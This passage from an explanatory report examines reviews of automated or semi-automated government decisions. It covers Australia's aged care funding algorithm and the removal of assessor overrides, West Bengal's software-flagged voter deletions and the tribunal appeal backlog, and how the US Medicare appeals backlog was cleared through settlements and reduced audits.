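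These rates seem surprisingly high for reviewers who can't override the tool. Many of the reviewers probably found wrong or incomplete answers. Some requests may have concerned other decisions by the assessment organisations, such as whether someone qualified for a service at all. The totals don't show how many changes resulted from corrected answers, or whether people received the level they thought they needed.

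More people withdrew than got a changed decision. Some of them may have got a new assessment, and others may have become too ill or tired to continue. Only the older person or a registered supporter has legal standing to ask for a review, so a daughter who wrote on her mother's behalf without registering first could have had her request rejected for that reason alone. The figures don't show how often this happened.

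Requests have become far more common. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition member of parliament David Batt, compares the 989 requests with 170 in all of 2024–25. Batt says the 989 arrived in five months, which would be about 14 times the old monthly rate. If the count ran to early June, the rate would be about ten times the old one.

Still, only a small share of people appear to contest their assessments. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, the 989 requests would equal around 1% of assessments over the same period, although many of the people assessed presumably had no complaint.

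Time is a particular problem for this group. In October 2025 the average wait for an assessment outside hospital was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Someone who waited that long, took the full 28 days to request a review and got an answer 90 days later would have spent more than five and a half months on the process. If their health had worsened meanwhile, the result would be outdated even if the reviewer had corrected every error in the original answers.

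Approval doesn't bring immediate help either. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of care on 30 June 2026, and that data from earlier in the year showed over 6,400 had died while waiting for funding. These deaths show that a late decision may be of little use to the person it concerns, but they don't prove that the algorithm set the wrong priorities, since very old and ill people die while waiting under any system.

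### How assessors lost the override

The department began developing prototypes in 2020. In 2022 it tested the tool in a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which actors played older people. Assessors could override the result. A larger trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments of real people, which the department used to develop the funding algorithm.

The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to check the data from the 2023 trial. The department had not yet decided whether a person would keep the final decision on funding. Taylor Fry treated the possibility that a person would keep it as important to its opinion, and said it had not examined whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The firm also thought it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding.

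Taylor Fry also found that assessors completed very few of the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. This may matter for people with dementia. The Hindustan Times article warns that the tool may underestimate cognitive needs. The shortage of early test data could be one cause, but the department later changed the algorithm using the much larger number of assessments from 2024–25.

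Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the override as part of its 2024–25 budget. Assessment organisations got the revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new law took effect. HelloCare (2026), a trade website, reported that many assessors had expected to keep their discretion. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told the site that the finished system betrayed the group's intentions.

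People who already had a home care package moved to the new programme without a fresh assessment, because the department considered it impractical to reassess them all. New applicants and people who later seek a higher level therefore bear most of the risk of an error.

### A Senate bill and two escalation routes

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation that initially concerned complaints about the system rather than the algorithm itself. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that critics thought this focus absurd. Within days the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight and accessible review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

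On 3 June the government announced its first exception, a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help.

A month later, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor Party opposed it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a government mechanism instead. The bill, introduced by the opposition's Anne Ruston, would let qualified assessors change the result on clinical grounds and require notices to explain how the tool contributed to the decision. It would also give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm's result was wrong.

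That last provision would cover people who had missed the 28-day deadline. They would still have to know about the right and use it, so the provision would not fully fix the problem across the system. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there.

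The government's alternative, announced in July, lets assessors refer a complex case to the department when the result doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Liao explains that assessors can change the information entered into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called referral "a sensible approach" but asked for clearer ways to appeal. Referral would help the 84-year-old woman only if her assessor noticed the problem, referred her case, and found an answer that could properly be changed.

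On 16 October the government announced a stronger route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has welcomed a government plan to change the law so that people can intervene when a funding level or priority is clearly incorrect. That change would be much more useful than the July route, because a reviewer could act even when every answer was accurate. But its value depends on how the government defines "clearly incorrect" and "exceptional", and on whether the older person can start the process without an assessor's help.

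### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that its main finding was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Anderson also concluded that officials had misunderstood, and might still misunderstand, important parts of the law they had drafted, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

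The department had defended the tool by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones. Anderson objected that the department's trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why officials pointed to thousands of trials while opposition politicians said the government had launched the system without a trial. Both were partly right, because the department had tested the questions extensively but had not tested the binding system that people faced in November 2025.

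Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public had no adequate explanation of how it turned answers into results. A year earlier, a department official had written that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because an expert with the equations could probably follow them, but the public did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was still unclear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result.

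He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The other was for plain-language explanations, publication of the rules and algorithms behind such decisions, and a way to seek review.

One finding, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, was that the department had not checked that all assessors using the tool held the clinical qualifications their contracts required. SocialMag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

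The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. He also called for a comprehensive review of the assessment legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer information about how to seek review, and stronger audits. The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

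Anderson considered many of the results people complained about inappropriate, but he did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or estimate how often they were wrong. His evidence on transparency, oversight and the law is strong, but it cannot show whether the tool is more or less accurate than the assessors it overrules. The Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026) says an investigation by the television programme *Four Corners* revealed a design that under-assesses need. The party had co-sponsored the override bill, so its description of the investigation is not neutral.

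In November a Senate committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations, including that the law be changed immediately to let clinicians override the algorithms during the assessment. The committee extended its inquiry until November 2027. Labor's senators did not comment on the recommendations and said they would wait for the final report.

### Overrides and equal treatment

The department's case for removing the override is that assessors were inconsistent. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told senators that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of approved packages were at the highest of the old system's four levels, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Differences in health or age may explain some of that gap, but are unlikely to explain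 all of it.

Pugh also cited $4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is much weaker evidence, because people can leave money unspent when they can't find a provider. Rae himself blamed providers' limited capacity when critics pointed to a $1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year.

An override could easily make decisions less accurate as well as less consistent. Suppose the tool sets the level correctly for 900 people in every 1,000 and one level too low for the other 100. Assessors then raise the level for 80 of those 100, but also for 70 people whose level was already right. The number of wrong results falls only from 100 to 90, and raising 150 people by one level costs between about $0.8 million and $3 million a year. With a fixed budget, that money would have to come from funding for people still in the queue.

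The remaining mistakes would be less harmful, though. Only 20 people would have too little care, compared with 100 before, and the other 70 would have more than they needed. A frail person who gets too little help may fall or have to move into a nursing home, so most people would probably prefer the second set of errors even if it cost somewhat more.

A second opinion could reduce the number of wrong results further. Suppose an independent clinician had to approve each override, and approved 90% of the justified ones and 20% of the others. There would then be 42 wrong results in every 1,000. At 200,000 assessments a year, the clinicians would review 30,000 proposed overrides, which would take about 19 full-time staff if each review took an hour. The rates are invented, and the government would need to measure the real ones, but the staffing cost looks modest for a programme that over 390,000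 people rely on.

The algorithm gives the same level to people with the same answers, which is what the department means by consistency, but two assessors may answer differently about the same person. Pugh acknowledged that the tool is only as strong as the information assessors enter. If corrected answers explain a large share of the changed reviews, much of the old inconsistency may have moved from the choice of level to the choice of answers.

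Banning overrides could even make this worse. An assessor who is sure the woman needs more help but cannot change the result has a reason to describe her as slightly less capable than she is. Auditors would struggle to detect that, whereas an open override leaves a written reason they can check. Anderson's finding about unverified qualifications is a good argument for limiting who may use an override, but an unqualified assessor can also enter the wrong answers.

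The exception for motor neurone disease suggests that some errors affect whole groups. Changing the rule is a better way to fix such errors than relying on thousands of separate overrides, because it also helps people whose assessor is timid or busy. But the department has to find the affected groups first, and officials could not tell senators how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

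It could collect that information without letting anyone override the result. Each assessor could record in the software the level they would have chosen, and a second clinician could reassess a sample of the cases where that level differed from the tool's. The government has promised to publish an independent review of both the funding and priority algorithms in the first half of 2027, and a few months of these records would give the reviewers much better evidence than complaints alone.

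## Voter rolls in West Bengal: judges reviewing millions of computer flags

In the Indian state of West Bengal, the reviewers were judges with full power to keep a voter on the electoral roll, unlike reviewers of Australian aged care decisions, who cannot override the software. The judges rejected 2.7 million voters, about four in five of whom appealed. Only 1,607 of the rejected voters got their names back in time for the state election of April 2026, and by 10 September the appeal tribunals had decided about 3% of their cases.

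### Whom the software flagged

The Election Commission of India runs the country's elections and keeps its voter rolls. In late October 2025 it began a "special intensive revision" of West Bengal's roll, which had 76.6 million names. Officials left 5.8 million of those names off the draft roll of 16 December, mostly because they had recorded the people as dead, absent or moved away.

The Commission's software also compared voters' details with the 2002 roll, from the previous intensive revision, and looked for "logical discrepancies". Hindustan Times' *Top court flags ‘logical discrepancy’ in West Bengal voter roll revision* lists seven kinds. A parent might be less than 15 or more than 50 years older than the voter, or a grandparent less than 40 years older. The father's name or the voter's gender might differ from the 2002 record. More than six people might claim the same parent, or someone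 over 45 might be missing from the 2002 roll.

These patterns can expose a person who has falsely claimed someone else's family as their own to get on the roll, but accurate records produce them too. A man whose father was 52 when he was born fails the age test even though every date is right. Names can also cause accurate records to be flagged. Krishnan reports in *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* that the MP Kalyan Banerjee attributed his son's inclusion on the list to the family surname, which is the anglicised form of Bandopadhyay.

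A flag produced a notice calling the voter to a hearing, where an official looked at documents such as school certificates. People made the deletions, so these were not automated decisions like the Robodebt debts, but software chose who had to prove again that they had the right to vote. In one border district, officials called nearly 800,000 voters to hearings, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists.

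Prabal (2025) reports in *Election Commission makes rare admission of technical glitch in West Bengal* that the same group found the Commission had switched on the software without written instructions. The Commission admitted to a related fault, in which an incomplete conversion of the 2002 roll into a searchable file had led the system to mark some voters as having no link to that roll and to generate notices for them.

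Published totals of the voters with discrepancies range from 12 million to 13.6 million. The higher figure circulated in December and appears in a 19 January order in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026), the main Supreme Court of India case about the revision. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Mandates Transparent Verification For 1.36 Crore Voters* has 13.6 million in its headline and 12.5 million in its text (a crore is ten million). By October, National Herald's *‘Logical discrepancies’ not upheld yet by Supreme Court* was using 12 million. Officials may have withdrawn some flags during the winter, or people may have rounded the number differently. On any of these counts, the software flagged between 17% and 19% of the draft roll. Officials resolved roughly half of the cases at the first hearings, which left about six million.

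| Stage | Who decided | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hearings, to February 2026 | Election officials | 12–13.6 million | About 6 million unresolved |
| Adjudication, February to April 2026 | About 700 judicial officers | 6 million | 3.28 million cleared, 2.72 million rejected |
| Appeals, since April 2026 | 19 tribunals | 3.83 million | 126,000 decided by 10 September |

### Three minutes a case

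Normally, election officers supplied by the state government would have decided the remaining cases. But the state government and the Commission disagreed about whether the officers were senior enough. In its order of 20 February, the Supreme Court of India spoke of a "trust deficit" between the two and, with their agreement, gave the work to judicial officers (lower-court judges). It expected the work to take a week or ten days.

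That was far too optimistic. Within days, the chief justice of the High Court in Calcutta reported that the 250 judges then available would need 80 days for what officials counted at the time as eight million cases, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Modifies Its Order In West Bengal SIR Matter* (2026). Even that estimate assumed 400 cases per judge per day. The Supreme Court let more junior judges take part, and two neighbouring states lent another 200. About 700 officers finished the six million cases in some six weeks:

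*6,000,000 cases ÷ 700 officers ÷ 42 days ≈ 200 cases per officer per day*

An officer who worked ten hours a day without a break would have had three minutes for each case. Later cases probably got less time, because the officers had decided just over a million cases by the evening of 9 March and had about five million left for the next four weeks, or some 250 per officer per day.

The judges worked in poor conditions. The High Court cancelled their leave, and they worked on Sundays. In its order of 10 March, the Supreme Court of India mentioned disruptions to the Commission's portal and delays in creating login accounts. In early April, a crowd surrounded seven of the judges at a government office in Malda district.

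The officers nevertheless cleared 55% of the voters, so they were not routinely approving the software's flags. It is much harder to tell whether they rejected the right people, because they gave no grounds for the deletions, according to National Herald. When voters complained about the missing grounds, the Supreme Court of India told them to go to the appeal tribunals. On 6 April the court ordered the Commission to publish the last list that night, even though some decisions still lacked a digital signature. The man with the older father could therefore find his name missing without learning whether the officer had doubted his birth certificate or never opened it.

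At a hearing on 13 April, the bench of Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi acknowledged the pressure and said it would rate even 70% accuracy as "excellent". The bench was expressing sympathy rather than estimating accuracy, but at 70%, 1.8 million decisions would be wrong. If the error rate were the same for voters cleared and voters rejected, the officers would have wrongly removed about 800,000 people and wrongly kept nearly a million.

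*Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that the Commission's lawyers cited a rejection rate of 47% at the same hearing, presumably to show that the flags were well founded. The final rate was 45%, but it covers only the cases left after the first hearings. The officers rejected between 20% and 23% of everyone the software flagged. A rejection also shows only that the papers did not satisfy an officer in a few minutes, and an eligible voter may have poor papers.

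Some people never got a decision. Bhattacharya and Mitra reported in The Indian Express in November that there were over 25,000 of them, although officials were unsure of the total. One of them, Monti Khatun, is a primary schoolteacher who could not vote even though officials had assigned her to election duty. Because nobody has formally rejected these people, they have nothing to appeal. State officials say that only judicial officers can close the cases, and in late October they wrote to the districts about reactivating those officers' logins.

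### Appeals that came after the vote

The Supreme Court ordered the creation of appeal tribunals on 10 March, and ten days later the Commission formally set up 19 of them under retired High Court judges. The tribunals started work on 13 April, after the rolls had closed for both phases of West Bengal's election. The rolls closed on 6 April for the vote on 23 April, and on 9 April for the vote on 29 April.

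On the day the first rolls closed, the state's chief electoral officer, Manoj Kumar Agarwal, said that people with pending appeals could not vote in this election but could vote in future ones if their appeals succeeded, according to Hindustan Times' *Names of 45% of ‘discrepancy’ voters found in West Bengal SIR*. A week later the Supreme Court of India relaxed this slightly, ordering the Commission to add anyone whose appeal succeeded by 21 April for the first phase, or by 27 April for the second.

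Scroll's *1,468 more names added to electoral rolls ahead of second phase* (2026) reports that the tribunals restored 139 people to the rolls before the first phase of voting and 1,468 before the second. Together, they make up about one in 1,700 of the people the judicial officers had rejected. To get through every excluded voter's appeal in those two weeks, each tribunal would have had to decide more than 8,000 a day.

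The judges refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending. They reasoned that if they allowed this, opponents could ask them to bar voters who had won but faced appeals against them. Granting both requests would have undone the officers' work just before polling. But the two groups did not face the same loss. If the tribunal later restored the man with the older father, he would regain his place on the roll but not his April vote. In November the court itself ruled that appeals against people already on the roll were not urgent, which makes the earlier comparison look weak.

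A few people got quick answers because the Supreme Court referred four or five urgent cases to a tribunal before the other tribunals opened. One case concerned a Congress party candidate in Murshidabad, who got back on the roll, stood for election and won his seat by about 8,000 votes. His case suggests that a reviewer could correct a mistake in days if the case was given priority.

The court indicated that it might intervene in the election where the number of excluded voters exceeded the winning margin. That could help a losing candidate, but it would not settle whether any individual voter's deletion was right.

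### Twelve years of work

Excluded voters filed 2.22 million of the 3.83 million appeals, and election officials filed the other 1.61 million against people whom the judicial officers had cleared. The Commission gave these figures to the Supreme Court in September. In April, Scroll had reported 2.7 million appeals from excluded voters and 0.7 million against inclusions. The number of appeals from excluded voters cannot have fallen by half a million while the tribunals decided so few cases, so the April breakdown was probably wrong.

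The later figures imply that 82% of the rejected voters appealed. The true share may be slightly lower, because some people filed twice. One man told Newslaundry he believed his second appeal was the one that had worked (*Only 1,468 voters restored for Bengal’s final phase rolls*, 2026). Still, the rate is far higher than the 20% of British disability claimants who ask for a reconsideration. People could appeal online or at a local government office, and with an election weeks away, they had a strong reason to do so immediately.

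So the failure in West Bengal was not that too few people sought review. The judicial officers had closed six million cases on paper, but the number of appeals equalled 64% of those cases, and most of the queue had simply moved to a much slower stage. Between 13 April and 10 September, the tribunals decided 126,000 appeals:

*126,000 appeals ÷ 150 days = 840 a day*

*3,705,000 remaining appeals ÷ 840 a day ≈ 4,400 days, or 12 years*

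The judicial officers had decided about 143,000 cases a day, 170 times as many. Under the earlier capacity formula, West Bengal had added a fast stage before a slow one without reducing the number of cases that would reach the slow one.

Much of the delay seems to come from the Commission's software. More than a dozen of the tribunal judges recorded complaints in the minutes of an 11 August meeting, according to the Hindi newspaper Jansatta, which cites The Indian Express. The judges could not use the portal to send notices to the parties, request further documents or hold video hearings, and appellants could not download decisions. Some of the judges had approved a standard notice in May, but nobody had added it to the system. The judges tried emailing notices through district officials instead, but called the response very disappointing. They also warned that some appeals filed on paper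 could get lost because officials had not digitised them.

This is legally external review by judges independent of the Commission, but in practice the judges depend on the Commission's computer system to contact the other side. One judge complained to the High Court in May that unnamed Commission sources were giving the press wrong figures on disposals, and that this hid the Commission's failure to provide a way of sending notices.

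Not every appeal needs a hearing. Newslaundry spoke to a man whose mother got back on the roll without one, and Justice Bagchi has noted that many people in Kolkata hold valid passports, so a tribunal could decide their cases quickly. But deciding appeals from documents alone mainly helps people whose documents are in order. Someone with an unusual family history or a misspelt name may need to explain it to the judge.

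### The officials' appeals

The 1.61 million appeals against cleared voters account for about five of the twelve years. In 7,335 polling booths, every voter the judicial officers cleared faces an appeal, according to an analysis by the Civic Research Group, a Kolkata collective, in Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea*. Those booths had fewer than four such voters each on average. The overall rate is more troubling. Officials have challenged about 49% of all decisions that went in a voter's favour, and it is hard to see how they could have studied that many files and found a reason to object to each.

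A senior Commission official told the newspaper that the appeals were "just a technicality" and that the voters concerned had been able to vote in April. They were able to vote, which is an important difference between them and the excluded voters. But a cleared voter still has to worry about losing the vote later, and each appeal takes up time that a tribunal could spend on somebody who has already lost it. The group counted 81,242 decisions on officials' appeals by November. If the total has not grown much since September, the tribunals have spent most of their effort on these appeals.

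Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for filing the appeals. In an October affidavit, the Commission told the Supreme Court that officers of the state's chief electoral officer had acted under their own statutory powers and had not brought the matter to the Commission, but it did not name the person who authorised the appeals. Sukhbir Singh Sandhu, one of the three election commissioners, had asked in an internal note in August who had authorised them, according to National Herald. Lawyers for the voters argue that the officers had no legal power to appeal at all.

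The Commission has a better case on the revision as a whole. West Bengal's overall deletion rate, 11.6%, was only the third highest of nine states. Serving judges, whom both sides had accepted, made the disputed decisions. The Commission also maintains that its members unanimously approved the main orders for the revision. But none of this answers the complaint about time, because the Commission knew the election calendar when it began flagging voters in December.

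### New priorities, and a question the court has not decided

In August the Supreme Court said it could not set a timetable for the tribunals (Jain 2026, *Can't Fix Timeline For Appellate Tribunals, Says Supreme Court*). It did say they should finish before the 2029 parliamentary election (Roy, *Supreme Court seeks ECI data on appeals pending over voters' exclusion/inclusion*). To meet that date for the excluded voters alone, the tribunals would have to make about 2,500 decisions a day, three times the rate up to September.

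On 23 November the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear excluded voters first and postpone the officials' appeals. It also told the Commission to add tribunals and find more premises in Kolkata. Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* adds that voters from Kolkata, which has municipal elections coming up, will go to the front of the queue. Even at the old rate, postponing the officials' appeals cuts an excluded voter's longest possible wait from twelve years to about seven.

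The next elections may still come before the appeals are decided. Lawyers have asked for the same priority in six other cities, which would bring the urgent group to about 200,000 appeals, or eight months' work at the old rate. Justice Bagchi warned that too many urgent cases would make the exercise unrealistic, according to ETV Bharat's *SC To Consider Plea To Extend Priority For Voter Appeals* (2026). The lawyer Prashant Bhushan suggested letting people vote in the municipal elections if their appeals are still pending. Police have been visiting appellants at home and asking for documents, and it is unclear whether those documents will reach the tribunals.

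Adding judges would work if there were enough of them. At half an hour per appeal and 1,600 working hours a year, the excluded voters' cases would take about 690 judges a full year. About 700 judges did the first round in six weeks. At their earlier speed of three minutes per case, they could clear the appeals in about 16 days, but the voters would get a second quick check instead of a proper review.

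Bhushan told the court that 93% of decided appeals had gone in favour of deleted voters. If that rate held for all 2.22 million appeals, the judicial officers would have wrongly removed about two million people, or three-quarters of those they rejected. It probably won't hold, because the tribunals have taken urgent cases first and perhaps easy ones too. But even at half that rate, more than a million people would have missed an election because of a mistake. Bhushan also said that deleted voters could have trouble getting subsidised food rations, and the judges told them to raise this with the High Court.

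The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the Commission may use logical discrepancies. Roy's *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR* reports that Justice Bagchi said on 28 October that the court had allowed the category in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement. When the Commission's lawyer argued that the discrepancies were logical, Justice Bagchi replied that this did not matter and the court had to examine whether creating patterns counts as "application of mind by human agency", according to National Herald.

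If the court rules against the category, it could order the Commission to restore everyone whom the judicial officers rejected, including the roughly 500,000 who never appealed. It might instead hold that the officers' findings stand regardless of how the software selected the cases, which would leave the excluded voters in the queue. In the wider litigation, opposition politicians want the Commission to answer 48 written questions under oath, including how many appeals its officials filed against cleared voters. The court will return to that request on 9 December.

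## Medicare payment appeals in the United States: how a backlog was cleared

West Bengal's tribunals would need 12 years to decide their remaining appeals at the pace of their first five months. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, once had a similarly long backlog. In September 2015, the office that hears its payment appeals had 886,418 cases waiting and was deciding about 79,000 a year, so clearing them would have taken 11 years. By the end of March 2023, only 663 appeals had been waiting longer than the law allows.

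Most of the appellants were hospitals and equipment suppliers seeking payment for care they had already provided, and people rather than software made many of the decisions they disputed. The case is therefore mainly useful as evidence about how to shorten a queue. (Annual appeal figures in this section are for American fiscal years, which end on 30 September.)

### Five levels of appeal

Private contractors process Medicare claims (bills) for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge. In 2014 they denied 128 million claims, about one in ten, according to *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A provider or patient can appeal a denial through four administrative levels and then in federal court.

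| Level | Who decides | Time limit | Appeals filed, 2010 | Appeals filed, 2014 | Denials fully reversed, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contractor that processes claims | 60 days | 2.6 million | 4.2 million | 36% |
| 2 | A separate contractor | 60 days | 265,000 | 897,000 | 19% |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | 90 days | 42,000 | 433,000 | 54% |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | 90 days | 1,300 | 4,600 | Not comparable |
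| 5 | A federal court | None | – | – | – |

The contest rate in 2014 was only about 3%, but 3% of 128 million denials is still some four million appeals.

Reviewers at every administrative level look at the case afresh, but the judges at level 3 also hold hearings, where a doctor can explain why a patient needed the treatment. They can admit new evidence if there is a good reason why it is late. They may also depart from local coverage policies, which bind the reviewers at level 1, as long as they explain why. The health department cited all three differences when it tried to explain the judges' high reversal rate. An internal evaluation of 60 decisions involving such policies found that the judge had applied the policy differently from the lower level in 30. As in British disability appeals, some of the 54% is probably also due to people with strong cases being more likely to keep appealing.

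An appellant whose judge misses the 90-day limit can take the case straight to the council at level 4. That was little help in 2014, when the council issued 91% of its decisions late.

### Auditors with a share of the recoveries

Recovery audit contractors are private firms that look for mistaken payments Medicare has already made. They earn a share of the money they recover. In an automated review, software searches paid claims for clear errors, such as two bills for one service, without anyone reading a medical record. In a manual review, the firm's staff ask the hospital for the patient's record and judge whether Medicare should have paid.

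Most of the audit denials in the hearings office's backlog came from manual reviews of short hospital stays. For example, a hospital might keep a man with chest pain overnight and bill Medicare for an inpatient stay. Up to three years later, an auditor reads the file and concludes that the hospital could safely have treated him as an outpatient. Medicare then demands its money back, although nobody disputes that the man needed care. Two competent doctors could disagree about such a case, so the hospital has a good reason to appeal.

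CMS expanded the audits nationwide in 2009. Level 3 appeals against auditors' denials rose from 201 in 2010 to 219,850 in 2014, accounting for 56% of the total increase at that level. Appeals also rose partly because denials increased generally and a few equipment suppliers and state health agencies appealed in very large numbers.

The way audits and appeals were funded made a backlog almost inevitable. Auditors were paid more when they found more money to recover, but the judges who heard the resulting appeals received none of it. Between 2010 and 2014, the hearings office's budget grew by 16% while its incoming appeals grew tenfold. CMS could also owe an auditor its fee while the hospital's appeal was still pending, and the administration asked Congress for the power to withhold the fee until the appeal had been decided at level 2.

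By early 2015 the hearings office was receiving a year's work every eight weeks. The average time to a decision rose from 95 days in 2009 to 415 in 2014 and about 547 in the first two months of fiscal 2015, according to the office's own figures in HHS's *Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals (OMHA)*. Judges issued 96% of their 2014 decisions late.

The average time to a decision kept rising long after the backlog began to shrink. It was 1,473 days, or about four years, for appeals decided in early 2020, according to JD Supra, by which time the backlog had fallen by about two thirds. The average covers only finished cases, so it rises when judges clear the oldest ones, even if new appellants face a shorter wait.

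### The hospitals' lawsuit

The American Hospital Association and three hospital organisations sued the health department in May 2014. They asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a legal duty, in this case deciding appeals within 90 days.

In December 2016 Judge James Boasberg ordered the department to clear the backlog by the end of 2020. The department objected that it could do so only by paying claims regardless of their merit, which Medicare law forbids. An appeals court overturned the order in August 2017 and told Boasberg to decide first whether compliance was possible. RevCycleIntelligence reported that the health secretary had forecast 950,500 pending cases by the end of fiscal 2021.

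In March 2018 Congress appropriated $182.3 million to reduce the backlog, and with this funding the department accepted that it could now comply within four years. Boasberg's order of 1 November 2018, reproduced in the American Hospital Association's *ALJ Delay Lawsuit*, required the department to cut a projected backlog of 426,594 appeals by 19% by the end of fiscal 2019, 49% by 2020 and 75% by 2021, and to eliminate it by the end of 2022.

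The department met the first three targets but said in September 2022 that it was unlikely to clear the backlog entirely. Boasberg then set a target of a 98% reduction by March 2023. The department achieved 99.84%, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Status Report* (2023), which both sides filed. Half of all pending appeals were then no more than 36 days old.

The final order's effect is unclear because the queue had already fallen by more than half from its peak when Boasberg issued it. Government lawyers had argued that targets were unnecessary because the new money and the drop in audit appeals would clear the backlog by 2022, and their forecast was only slightly too optimistic. The lawsuit as a whole may have mattered more than the order. CMS made its first settlement offer three months after the hospitals sued, and Congress provided the money while the case was open.

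### What emptied the queue

The government filed regular statistics with the court. *Medicare Appeals Dashboard FY 2019 Q4* (2020) and *Medicare Appeals Dashboard* (2022), both from the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, record about 1.31 million appeals that left the queue between October 2015 and December 2021.

| How appeals left the queue | Appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and dismissals, excluding settlements listed separately | 614,000 | 47% |
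| Settlements | 467,000 | 36% |
| Combined with similar appeals | 157,000 | 12% |
| Sent back to level 2 to resolve | 66,000 | 5% |
| A scheme for repeated claims | 6,000 | Under 1% |

The first row overstates the number of hearings, because a judge can dismiss an appeal without ruling on its merits. Combining appeals also lowers the count, but somebody still has to decide the combined case. Of the 663 late appeals left in 2023, about 58 each contained at least 30 claims, and some such appeals contain thousands.

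The drop in new appeals reduced the backlog more than anything listed in the table. The office received about 240,000 appeals in 2015 and 30,000 in 2020. If 240,000 had kept arriving every year and the office had removed only as many as it actually did, about 1.08 million appeals would have been waiting in December 2021 instead of 52,641.

Much of this came from changing the decisions that people were contesting. From October 2013, a new rule treated an inpatient stay as generally appropriate if the doctor expected the patient to need care across two midnights. For more than two years, CMS and Congress also stopped auditors from reviewing most short stays. CMS later cut auditors' look-back period for certain reviews from three years to six months, and required auditors to let hospitals discuss a finding before Medicare took the money back. By 2020 the hearings office received only about 1,200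 appeals a year against auditors' denials. Some of this improvement came from less auditing, so Medicare presumably missed some payments it should have recovered.

Settlements removed appeals fastest. Between August and October 2014, CMS offered hospitals 68% of the amount payable on denied short stays if they withdrew their appeals. A hospital had to settle all its eligible claims or none. The hearings office recorded 246,243 appeals closed through hospital settlements in 2016, nearly three times as many as it decided that year. Later schemes covered other appellants, including one that offered 62% to those with fewer than 500 appeals.

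Suppose a hospital has 100 denied stays worth $5,000 each. The settlement pays $340,000 without anyone establishing which denials were wrong. If the hospital refuses and judges fully reverse 57% of the denials, the rate for auditors' cases in 2014, it gets $285,000 plus interest after a wait of years, and has to pay its lawyers. An average hospital therefore had good reason to accept, but one that expected to win 90% of its cases gave up $110,000 for faster payment if it settled.

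**More judges** appear to account for only a small share of the appeals removed. The new money paid for about 80 more staff for the judges, according to HealthLeaders. Leaving out settlements, the office closed about 92,000 appeals in 2018 and 129,000 in 2020. Over the three years after 2018, it closed roughly 58,000 more than it would have at the 2018 rate, or about 4% of all the removals in the table. This estimate is rough because the new staff also worked on settlements, but it suggests that clearing the backlog through hiring alone would have taken far longer.

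The department was slow to address the obvious inefficiency of repeated claims. A patient's oxygen equipment can generate a claim every month, so one mistaken judgment about medical need can lead to 12 denials and 12 appeals a year. GAO found that a supplier who won the first appeal generally still had to pursue the others separately. In a trial that began in 2016, level 2 reviewers discussed oxygen and diabetic supplies with some suppliers and could reopen related cases waiting at level 3. The trial probably explains most of the 66,000 appeals sent back.

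### Deciding 1,000 claims from a sample of 50

Statistical sampling produced much smaller savings than expected. Under a pilot that began in July 2014, a judge could decide a random sample of an appellant's claims and apply the result to all of them, provided the appellant had at least 250 claims in dispute.

For example, a supplier has 1,000 denied claims of $200 each, so $200,000 is at stake. The judge draws 50 at random, hears them and finds that Medicare should have paid 30. The sample's success rate is 60%, so the supplier receives 60% of the total:

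*30 ÷ 50 × $200,000 = $120,000*

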